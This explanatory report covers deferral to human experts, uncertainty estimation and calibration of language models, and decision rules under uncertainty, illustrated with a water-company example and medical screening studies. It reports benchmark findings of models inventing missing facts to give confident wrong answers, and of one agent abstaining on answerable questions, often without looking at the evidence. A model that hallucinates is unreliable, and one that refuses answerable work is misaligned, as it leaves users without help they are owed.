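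*Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) argues for the trained design because it optimises the balance between the model's performance and reliance on experts, which a confidence threshold sets only by rule of thumb. The trained design also needs more data. According to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer*, earlier methods needed a decision on every training case from every person who might receive it, while its own method needs only one person's decision per case. The paper tests this method in fraud detection with nine simulated analysts, whose mistakes may be more regular, and so easier to learn, than those of real staff.

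### When new cases differ from old ones

Either design can fail under distribution shift, when new cases differ from those used to build or test the system. For the water company, a new type of sensor or a second river could cause this. Montreuil, who develops trained deferral methods, lists this weakness among the methods' main limitations.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, expected uncertainty thresholds to work better outside the training data than trained deferral rules, which may learn patterns that hold only in that data. They compared two trained rules with thresholds on each of five uncertainty estimates, using 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. A good rule hands over the images that the model would get wrong, so accuracy on the remaining images should rise as the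 rule defers more.

Even on ordinary test images, the trained rules raised accuracy only at first, and it began to fall once one rule had deferred about 15% of the images and the other about 40%. One of the rules had mostly learned to defer images that showed glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. A clinic might want a doctor to see those patients anyway, but the rule had not learned which images the model was likely to get wrong. Both rules were also very sensitive to the cost setting, and the researchers had to train ten versions of each to cover a range of deferral rates. Three of the five thresholds worked as intended, while another made accuracy worse the more it deferred.

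The researchers then simulated a shift by adding noise or blur to the images. With noise, one of the trained rules consistently handed over images the model had classified correctly. Only two of the uncertainty methods still worked properly, and one gave values so small that setting a threshold would be impractical.

These results favour thresholds, but the test was poorly suited to measuring the main advantage of trained rules. No doctor read the deferred images, and the score covered only the images that the models kept, so a rule that had learned which images doctors read well would not have scored higher for it. The researchers also tried real photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data, but every model classified these so badly that the researchers saw no point in testing deferral. The evidence on how deferral works when images differ from the training data therefore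 comes only from artificial noise and blur.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) studied a different task, in which software marks each pixel of an eye photograph as blood vessel or background. Deferring 25% of pixels cut the error rate on the remaining pixels from 6.4% to 1.3%, a drop of about 80%. The 20 test images came from the same collection as the training images, so there was no distribution shift, and no person corrected the deferred pixels. The error rates imply that only about one in five deferred pixels was wrong, so most of a reviewer's time would have gone to confirming correct answers.

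The error rate depended heavily on how the software chose which pixels to defer. Maganti estimated uncertainty by rotating and flipping each image and checking whether the answer changed. Deferring the most uncertain quarter of each image cut the error rate by 79.5% with this method, compared with 42.4% with the more common method of switching off random parts of the network. Rescaling the confidence figures to improve calibration didn't help, because it didn't change how the pixels were ranked by uncertainty.

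In a separate test of shift, deferral cut the error rate by 45.6% on clean images, by only 7.9% after mild noise and blur, and by 25.0% after strong noise and blur. Results were more encouraging on real photographs from two other collections. The software marked vessels less accurately, but the chance that a wrong pixel had a higher uncertainty score than a right one barely changed, from 85.0% to 84.6% in one collection and 83.5% in the other. Maganti concludes that deferral remains reliable when it matters most. The results on noisy images contradict this, and Maganti does not report how many errors deferral removed in the other two collections, only how well the uncertainty scores separated wrong pixels from right ones.

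Thresholds also fail to catch some errors even without any shift. Maganti points out that the software sometimes misses a thin vessel and labels it as background with high confidence. No threshold on uncertainty will send that pixel to a person.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) propose switching between deferral policies as conditions change. Their two methods estimate how much relevant knowledge the model lacks and use that estimate to choose a policy. They report that both methods beat the best earlier ones in fraud detection. The water company might use a trained rule while alarms resemble past ones, then send every alarm to a chemist when they no longer do. But the switch depends on an uncertainty estimate, and Maganti's results on noisy images show that such estimates can get worse just when the company needs them.

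Shifts of this kind also occur in hospitals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). The system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without affecting patients' care, and found that the new cases differed so much that they had to reset its threshold. The company should expect to reset its own threshold after any change to its sensors or water sources, which means having people label a sample of new alarms.

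### Deferral in breast screening

CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to add deferral to an existing diagnostic model. As Wundram and Baumgartner describe it, the method tunes a range of confidence scores in which the model should defer the diagnosis, and the model's answer stands outside that range. Reviewing alarms only when the chance of contamination is between 2% and 36% is the same kind of rule.

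On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The test used opinions the radiologists had already given, so it could not show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew that the software had passed them only the doubtful cases.

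A Swedish trial, MASAI, tested AI on women as they went through screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

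The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists decided which women to call back, and the software automated only the decision of whether to use a second reader.

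The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard group (1.76 per 1,000). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did.

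Other results were stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group (p = 0.031), and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Lund University also reports that with AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers. The increase was less certain in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. At that point, screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

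Deciding who needed a second reader saved reading time, but it isn't clear how much it helped find the extra cancers. The marks on the images may have helped more, and no group in the trial had only the marks or only the selective second reading.

*Performance across different versions* also shows where this kind of sorting is weakest. Researchers ran two versions of the software, including the one in MASAI, on past mammograms. MASAI's version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the other 55%. A newer version raised the figure for cancers found at screening to 93.5%, but left the figure for interval cancers almost unchanged at 44.5%. The women whose cancers are hardest to see are therefore the most likely to lose their second reader, although a second reader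 could not have caught every interval cancer, because some develop after the screening.

### Handing over partway through a task

When an agent makes many decisions in a row, its overall chance of failure is a poor guide to when it should hand a decision to a person. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of failure, and one failure ruins the task, the task fails about 40% of the time. If the agent handed over every task with more than a 5% chance of failure, it would hand over all tasks like this one before starting them.

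Lin and colleagues recommend a different quantity, the gain from intervening now, which is the expected value of the result if someone steps in minus the expected value if the agent carries on. Intervening makes sense when this gain outweighs the burden of doing so. The gain can differ greatly between two tasks with the same chance of failure, because an agent that has opened the wrong file can close it, but one that has emailed the wrong person can't take the message back. Chow's rule is a special case in which declining is the only intervention and always has the same payoff. The gain then rises with the chance of failure, so a threshold on that chance is enough to decide when to decline.

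Suppose the company's software is about to open a valve that brings in water from a neighbouring district. There is a 10% chance that this is a mistake and will spread the contamination. If an error costs £1,000, opening the valve now costs £100 on average, while handing the decision to the reviewer with the 3% error rate costs £50.

But new sensor readings are due in ten minutes. On eight nights out of ten they would reduce the software's chance of error to 1%, and on the other two they would raise it to 46%. If the software waits, then opens the valve when the chance of error is 1% and hands over the decision when it is 46%, the average cost is 0.8 × £10 + 0.2 × £50 = £18. Waiting is therefore the best choice as long as a ten-minute delay costs less than £32.

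Once the software has opened the valve and the water has mixed, a review only adds £20 to the loss if nobody can undo the damage. This is true even though the chance of a mistake may now be 46%, based on the readings, which is a much stronger warning than before. The best time to hand over is often just before the irreversible step, when the software has gathered most of the evidence and a person can still act on it. The software also has to allow for the person's delay, so if the chemist needs two hours to arrive, it has to call two hours before the valve must open.

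Choosing that moment requires a good estimate of how uncertainty will develop. *Pre-emptive learning to defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* found that underestimating how uncertainty accumulates over later steps can produce poor deferral rules. For example, if the water company's software predicted that the new readings would settle the matter every night, it would estimate the cost of waiting at £10 instead of £18. It would then wait even if the delay cost £35, although handing over the decision immediately would be cheaper.

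*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) proposes a rule for when a language-model agent should take a recovery step. At several points in a task, the rule estimates the chance that an error has occurred, the chance that the task will fail without recovery, and the benefit of recovering now. It triggers recovery only once, the first time all three are high enough. The researchers choose the thresholds by testing them on past runs, with a limit on how often recovery may harm a run that contained no error.

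This rule compares recovering now with never recovering, so the agent may recover too early. In the valve example, handing over immediately is better than never handing over (£50 against £100), but waiting for the readings is better still. Higher thresholds would reduce this problem but could delay help the agent needs at once.

Intervening can also disrupt a task that was going well. Suppose an agent fails on 20 tasks out of 100, and a second model watches and corrects it. If the corrections rescue 30% of the failures and spoil 10% of the successes, they save six tasks and ruin eight. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that corrections from language-model critics consistently made agents that usually succeed do worse, in some cases drastically. Agents that usually fail improved, but only by about 1 to 3 percentage points even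 with an idealised critic.

Better predictions of failure made little difference, because the results depended mainly on how the agent responded to being corrected. The paper recommends running a small pilot to count rescues and disruptions before relying on such a system, and advises against intervening in the early steps. These figures may not apply to deferral, since the critics sent advice back to the same agent. A person who takes over doesn't depend on the agent's response to correction, but must work out what the agent has already done.

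Some errors need no intervention. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that language models differ in how well they recover from their own mistakes, and uses the record of a task so far to predict whether the model will correct its current error. Its method had the smallest advantage over simpler ones for agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, where asking a language model directly already gave competitive predictions. An agent that mistypes a search will probably notice when the results make no sense, so nobody needs to interrupt it. If it has mistyped an account number and the next step is a payment, waiting to see whether it notices is much riskier.

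## Can a machine tell when it does not know?

A rule for handing over decisions needs an estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong. A classifier provides one directly, because it assigns a probability to each label. A language model writes sentences, so its developers have to derive an estimate from its text or its internal calculations, then compare that estimate with past results to find out whether it is reliable.

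### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the chance that the model would write exactly those words. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower, since five tokens at 90% each give 59% and ten give 35%. Developers can instead use the geometric mean per token, which is 90% in both cases, but Lin and colleagues warn that such corrections reduce the effect of length without removing it. The probability also depends on wording. If a model is equally likely to write "burst main" and "a main has burst", neither answer can get more than 50%, even though both mean the same thing.

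Asking the model for a percentage avoids these problems and works with any model. But the percentage is just more generated text, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right. Lin and colleagues report that large models can be roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable instructions, but that training models on people's ratings of their answers can make them more overconfident and their stated confidence less reliable.

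Servajean and Servajean asked three models from 2025, including GPT-5, to make simple either-or judgements, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and then to rate their confidence on a five-point scale. An easy task gives a model clearer evidence, which makes it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the researchers compared how well each model's ratings did this with the best possible for its level of skill. A ratio of 1 would mean that the ratings reflected all the evidence available to the model. Every ratio was above 0.5 but below 1, so the ratings were useful but did not reflect all of that evidence. The models also changed their answers sensibly when told that one kind of mistake was riskier.

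Developers can also ask a model the same question several times and check how often its answers agree. Suppose the water company asks a model ten times what set off an alarm. Seven answers give a faulty sensor as the cause, each in different words, two give a burst main and one gives a chemical spill. A method that treats every phrasing as a separate answer would make the model look completely uncertain.

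Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers imply each other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 1.16 bits. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 3.32 bits, and ten with the same meaning would give zero.

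Zero entropy doesn't mean the answer is right, because a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it ten times. Grouping is also harder for agents. Lin and colleagues point out that whether two actions count as the same depends on their consequences in the task. Closing either of two valves might cut off the same street, or closing one might cut off a hospital.

The remaining method uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a network as it works and predicts something about the answer, such as whether it will be right. A probe can pick up information that doesn't appear in the text. But developers need labelled examples to train it, and they need access to the network's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

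None of these figures alone shows why a model is uncertain. Software should ask the user when a request is unclear, and search or consult an expert when a fact is missing. If it records only "60% confident" in both cases, it cannot choose between these responses.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it needs no bins. Lower is better on both measures.

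AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative confidence figures score 50%. The three forecasters who rated the same ten alarm labels earlier score as follows.

| Forecaster | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate (60% for every label) | 0 | 0.24 | 50% |
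| Sorting (80% or 40%) | 0 | 0.20 | 71% |
| Overconfident (100% or 99%) | 0.396 | 0.392 | 100% |

The overconfident forecaster's calibration error comes from its four wrong labels, which make up 40% of the total and are each off by 0.99. Calibration error alone cannot distinguish the base-rate forecaster from the sorting one, but the Brier score can, because it also rewards discrimination. The overconfident forecaster has the worst Brier score, although changing its 99% forecasts to 0% would give it a perfect score of zero.

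Calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose the software raised 50 alarms at 71% confidence, half of them correct, and 50 at 79% confidence, all of them correct. In a single bin from 70% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the error is zero. If narrower bins separate the two groups, each has a gap of 21 percentage points, and the error is 0.21. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method scores best, so a calibration figure is hard to interpret without its binning rule.

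### Listing every answer that might be true

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, produces a prediction set instead of a confidence figure. Suppose the company has 99 past alarms with known causes that it did not use to train its software. For each one, it calculates an error score, such as one minus the probability the software gave to the true cause. For a 90% target, it uses the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new alarm, the prediction set contains every cause with a score at or below that cut-off.

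If the 90th score is 0.85, the list includes every cause with a probability of at least 15%. Suppose the software assigns an alarm a 70% probability of a faulty sensor, 20% of a burst main and 10% of a chlorine leak. The list then contains the sensor and the main. If four causes have 25% each, the list contains all four, and the operator can see from its length that the software has hardly narrowed down the cause.

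The list is guaranteed to contain the true cause at least 90% of the time. If the new alarm resembles the 99 old ones, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest, and in 90 of those places it falls at or below the cut-off. In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the past score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the software's probabilities are badly wrong, but the lists will then be longer than necessary.

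Formally, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. A new type of sensor or a second river could break this condition. Lin and colleagues point out that the steps of an agent's task can also break it, because each step depends on what the agent did before.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average. Suppose nine in ten alarms are routine, and the list contains the true cause for 96% of them. The rest are unusual, and the list contains the true cause for only 36% of those. The overall rate is the promised 90% (0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36%), but an operator facing an unusual alarm has a list that probably omits the true cause. The company could calculate a separate cut-off for unusual alarms, but it would need enough past examples, and unusual alarms are rare by definition.

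The average is also taken over the different sets of past cases the company might have collected. With only 99 cases, the true rate for the cut-off the company gets could easily be 85% or 95%. The list also can never include a cause that the software has no label for.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's probabilities add up to 100% across the labels it has. If the company's software has labels for fourteen causes and a fifteenth sets off the alarm, it will still divide 100% among the fourteen, and one of them may get nearly all of it. High confidence may therefore mean only that one label fits better than the others.

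Developers can add a separate check that measures how far a new reading lies from past ones. This can catch unusual combinations, such as cloudiness and chlorine levels that are each normal but have never occurred together. But someone has to choose how unusual a reading must be to trigger a warning. If the check flags anything more unusual than 99% of past readings, and the sensors report hourly, it will produce about 88 false warnings a year even if nothing changes. Raising the threshold would produce fewer warnings but miss more real changes.

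Measures of familiarity can also be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues used photographs of animals and vehicles to train networks that estimate how probable an image is. The networks then gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to pictures of animals and vehicles. A new pollutant can also be missed because none of the company's sensors responds to it, in which case the readings will be normal and no check on them can help. Conversely, a replacement sensor may make safe water look strange.

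It is hard to know which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model, because outsiders rarely have its full training data. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, so any confident description of one must be invented. It reports that a model's behaviour on these concepts is a reliable guide to its behaviour on real but rare ones. This makes testing much easier, because testers can make up concepts instead of trying to prove that a model has never come across a real one, which few people can do.

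### Whether models hold back when they should

An accurate confidence figure is of little use if the model answers even when the figure is low. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. In one example, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers counted a reply as abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for instance by pointing out that the weight was missing.

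Results ranged from nearly perfect abstention on one set of questions that nobody can answer to almost none on a medical dataset. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt while working through a question, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. Giving them more room to reason generally made this worse.

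The reasoning result comes from only two models, and all 20 models are now old. The scoring is also imperfect, because another language model classified which answers counted as abstention, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) removes the need for a judge by training a model to write "I don't know" in a fixed form that a program can detect.

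A model may fail to abstain even when it has detected that something is wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five small open models mathematics problems from an existing dataset, whose creators had made the problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The instructions told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on between 17% and 54% of the unsolvable problems. On the rest, they either made up what was missing or repeated their reasoning until they reached the length limit.

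The researchers then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. Models could often explain what was wrong with the problem too, but the researchers' question had already told them it was unanswerable. The probes are better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, most of them distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones with over 80% accuracy, using only the numbers inside the model.

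A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so this doesn't prove that the models "knew" in any fuller sense, but it does suggest a practical remedy. When the researchers monitored these internal signals and steered the models towards abstaining, the weakest model abstained on 61% of unsolvable problems, up from 17%, and the strongest on 78%, up from 54%. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

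### What tests of current models show

Some of the newest models have the opposite fault. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question offered four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In one version the four answers included the right one, and in the other a wrong answer replaced it. A model that can detect when the right answer is missing should abstain much more often in the second version.

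| Model | Abstained with the right answer present | Abstained with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. How often a model abstained depended far more on which model it was than on whether a right answer was available. The differences between models are too large to dismiss, but the exact rates are uncertain because language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review. A model may sometimes have abstained because the supposedly right answer was doubtful.

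Astra abstained selectively, however. The published rates imply that when the right answer was present, Astra chose it on about 34 questions in 100, chose a wrong one on 3 and abstained on the other 63. It was therefore right more than nine times in ten when it answered. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right answer on about 58 questions in 100 and a wrong one on 42. A company could rely on the answers Astra gave, but would need someone to handle the questions it left unanswered.

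*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about changes in land from satellite images, shows that a model can decline unanswerable questions without often declining answerable ones. Twelve of its questions lack enough evidence for an answer, and each model attempted them three times, making 36 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained in 35 of these runs, but in fewer than 5% of runs on answerable questions that asked them to recognise something. Astra abstained in all 36 but also in 38.8% of the recognition runs, where it usually gave up after two tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5 of the 36. The twelve questions are a small sample of one narrow kind of problem, but Astra's result suggests a simple improvement, which is to require agents to look at the evidence before they can abstain.

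Developers' own reports are harder to compare. The Next Web (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Astra's rate of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. This could be because the model knows more or because it answers less often, and the Arctic results suggest that answering less often at least partly explains the fall. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety, also describes Astra as less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. This doesn't conflict with its high rate of abstention, because refusing a request as unsafe is different from declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

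Anthropic's models have improved too, but not with every release. Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on its system card. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article, reports that the later Claude Opus 5 is more prone to hallucination than Fable 5. A company that switches to a newer or cheaper model should therefore retest how often the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining.

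### Why models give confident wrong answers

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proposed one explanation in 2024. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them. Suppose a model's training text states many people's birthdays, and 20% of those statements are about someone whose birthday appears only once. The reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimate for new types of alarm implies that about 20% of birthday statements in new text of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays the model has never read.

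A model that imitates such text faithfully must produce statements of this kind about 20% of the time. It has no information about the dates, and almost every possible date is wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala proved that the rate at which a calibrated model invents such facts can't fall much below the share of facts that appear only once in its training data.

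"Calibrated" here means that the model's probabilities for pieces of text match how often they occur, which is different from being right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The proof doesn't make invention inevitable in a finished product, since a model can look the birthday up or say that it doesn't know, as Lin and colleagues point out. But the proof does explain why imitating human writing more faithfully would not remove the problem.

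The other explanation is that tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Developers who select models for high scores will therefore tend to select models that guess. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 90% for a penalty of 9 points.

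Changing the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On the Arctic questions with the right answer present, GPT-5.6 Sol beats Astra by about 58 points to 34 if only right answers count, but Astra wins by about 31 to 16 if each wrong answer subtracts a point.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, uses this second kind of score in its AA-Omniscience test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe the test, which has 6,000 questions and a scale from −100 to 100, where a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero. Losing one point for a wrong answer is still a mild penalty, because a model gains on average by answering whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. The water company pays £20 for a perfect review and £1,000 for a wrong label, so it would want its software to answer only when the chance of being right is above 98%.

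The company's other measure, which it calls the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that never abstains has a rate of 100%, even if it makes only one mistake in 6,000 questions. A hallucination rate in a system card may measure something different.

There is some direct evidence that rewards matter. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of one model saved at successive stages of training. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made the model worse at abstaining. This fits the theory, because a program that checks for the right number gives no credit for pointing out that the problem has no answer. But this evidence comes from one family of models, and the newest models' high rates of abstention suggest that training can also improve abstention.

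### Confidence over a long task

An agent may be well calibrated at every step and still give a poor estimate of whether it will finish the task. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 1/4. But the true chance that both succeed is 1/2 if both succeed on heads, and 0 if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

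The correct calculation multiplies the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds *given that the first did*. This is 1/2 × 1 in the first case and 1/2 × 0 in the second. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between them, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

At the water company, an agent might use the same old map of the pipes to choose a valve and then a pump. If the map is right, both choices will probably be right, but if it is wrong, both may fail. Multiplying the success rates of the two steps would then underestimate the chance that the task succeeds.

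Small errors in calibration can push the estimate the other way. An agent that is 95% confident in each of four independent steps, but right on only 80% of them, will estimate its chance of finishing at 81% when the true figure is 41%. Lin and colleagues found this effect in chains of four unrelated questions. The models' calibration error rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 on single questions to between 0.36 and 0.53 when the researchers multiplied the confidence figures to cover the chain.

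They also tested four models as agents. At every step, each model stated its chance of completing the whole task. Two models searched for answers to 300 questions, with a limit of six steps. Two small open models carried out simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and moving it, with a limit of 50 steps. The researchers compared the stated chances with a baseline that used only the step number and was fitted to other runs of the same task.

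| Model | Step limit | Stated chance minus actual success rate, early steps | Same, late steps | AUROC of stated chance | AUROC of step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | −10 points | +29 points | 59% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | +25 points | +61 points | above the step number | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50 | −12 points | +42 points | 53% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | +30 points | +83 points | 29% | 77% |

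Stated confidence separated successes from failures better than the step number for Gemini, about as well for Qwen2.5-32B, and much worse for both models on the household tasks. Llama's figure of 29% means its stated confidence was usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. The step number works well on these tasks because successful runs end early. Runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time, so an agent still working at step 45 will probably fail, whatever confidence it states.

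All four models became more overconfident towards the end of a task, which an average over all steps can hide. For Qwen2.5-32B, early underconfidence partly cancelled late overconfidence. Adjusting its figures to match past results overall therefore made them look almost perfectly calibrated but left the late errors nearly unchanged. For Llama, the same kind of adjustment reduced the calibration error to almost zero by replacing nearly every figure with about 11%, the average success rate over all the points measured, which is what the base-rate forecaster would give.

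The household tasks also confirmed that success at one step is linked to success at others. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's true success rates for each of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without a step that took it further from the goal, which underestimated the actual figure of 62%. The agent's own forecasts late in the task, by contrast, made it look much better than it was.

These results show a weakness in any plan to call a person when the agent's confidence drops. In runs that contained a mistake, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Each model's confidence in the mistaken action averaged above 84%, yet no more than 10% of those runs went on to succeed. The results don't settle how current frontier models behave on long tasks, because Gemini had at most six steps and only 13 measurements from late in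 a run, and both models in the 50-step tests were small.

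## How do you plan when no probabilities can be trusted?

The water company has no record of similar reservoirs to calibrate against, but its board still has to choose a size. Suppose it has narrowed the choice to three designs: a large reservoir, a small one, and an expandable one with a dam that engineers could raise later. The table shows what each would cost over fifty years, in millions of pounds, in three possible futures. The figures are invented and include construction and losses from water shortages.

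| Design | Wet future | Middle future | Dry future | Worst case | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Small | 40 | 90 | 150 | 150 | 93.3 | 50 |
| Expandable | 60 | 95 | 130 | 130 | 95 | 30 |

A choice's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best choice for that future. In the wet future, the small reservoir is best, at £40 million, and the large one has a regret of £60 million. The lowest figure in each of the last three columns belongs to a different design, so the board's choice depends on which column it uses.

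### Three rules and the objections to them

The large reservoir has the best worst case, because it never costs more than £100 million. Choosing the option with the best worst case is a rule called maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. It assumes the board should prepare for the worst future on its list, however unlikely. This makes sense if one very bad result would ruin the company. The standard objection is that only the worst case counts. If the small reservoir cost £101 million in the dry future instead of £150 million, the board would still build the large one, saving £1 million if the climate turned dry but spending £60 million more if it turned wet.

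Averaging each reservoir's costs across the three futures favours the small reservoir, at £93.3 million. This rule, associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, assumes that futures are equally likely unless there is reason to think otherwise. But the result depends on how the engineers divide up the futures. If they split the dry future into "dry" and "very dry", with the same costs in both, the averages become £100 million for the large reservoir, £107.5 million for the small one and about £103.8 million for the expandable one. The board would then switch to the large reservoir without having learned anything new about the weather.

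The expandable reservoir has the smallest maximum regret. Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951, and it suits a board that expects people to judge it later by what it could have done instead. But adding an option the board would reject can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose a consultant suggests a desalination plant that would cost £170 million in the wet future, £140 million in the middle one and £60 million in the dry one, when it could sell water to neighbouring districts. The plant comes last under all three rules. But it lowers the best possible cost in the dry future to £60 million, which raises the expandable reservoir's largest regret to £70 million and leaves the large one's at £60 million. Under this rule, the board should now build the large reservoir, even though neither design has changed.

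As a compromise, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each design by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. The board should build the small reservoir if the best case gets more than half the weight, the large one if it gets less than about 43%, and the expandable one if the weight is in between. Board members who couldn't agree on the odds would probably also disagree about how much weight to give the best case.

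### Which odds would change the choice

The board can also work backwards and ask how likely the dry future would have to be before a different design became the cheapest on average. Suppose it holds the chance of the middle future at 1/3. If the chance of the dry future is d, the chance of the wet one is 2/3 − d, and the small reservoir costs on average

40 × (2/3 − d) + 90 × 1/3 + 150 × d = 56.7 + 110d.

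The same calculation gives 71.7 + 70d for the expandable reservoir and 100 for the large one. The small reservoir is cheapest when the chance of the dry future is below 0.375, the expandable one between 0.375 and about 0.405, and the large one above that. These thresholds depend on the chance of the middle future, and would be 0.5 and about 0.57 if that chance were zero.

This question is much easier for the board than "what is the probability of a dry future?", because the board only has to decide whether the chance is well below or well above 40%. If everyone agrees on that, they can stop arguing about the exact figure.

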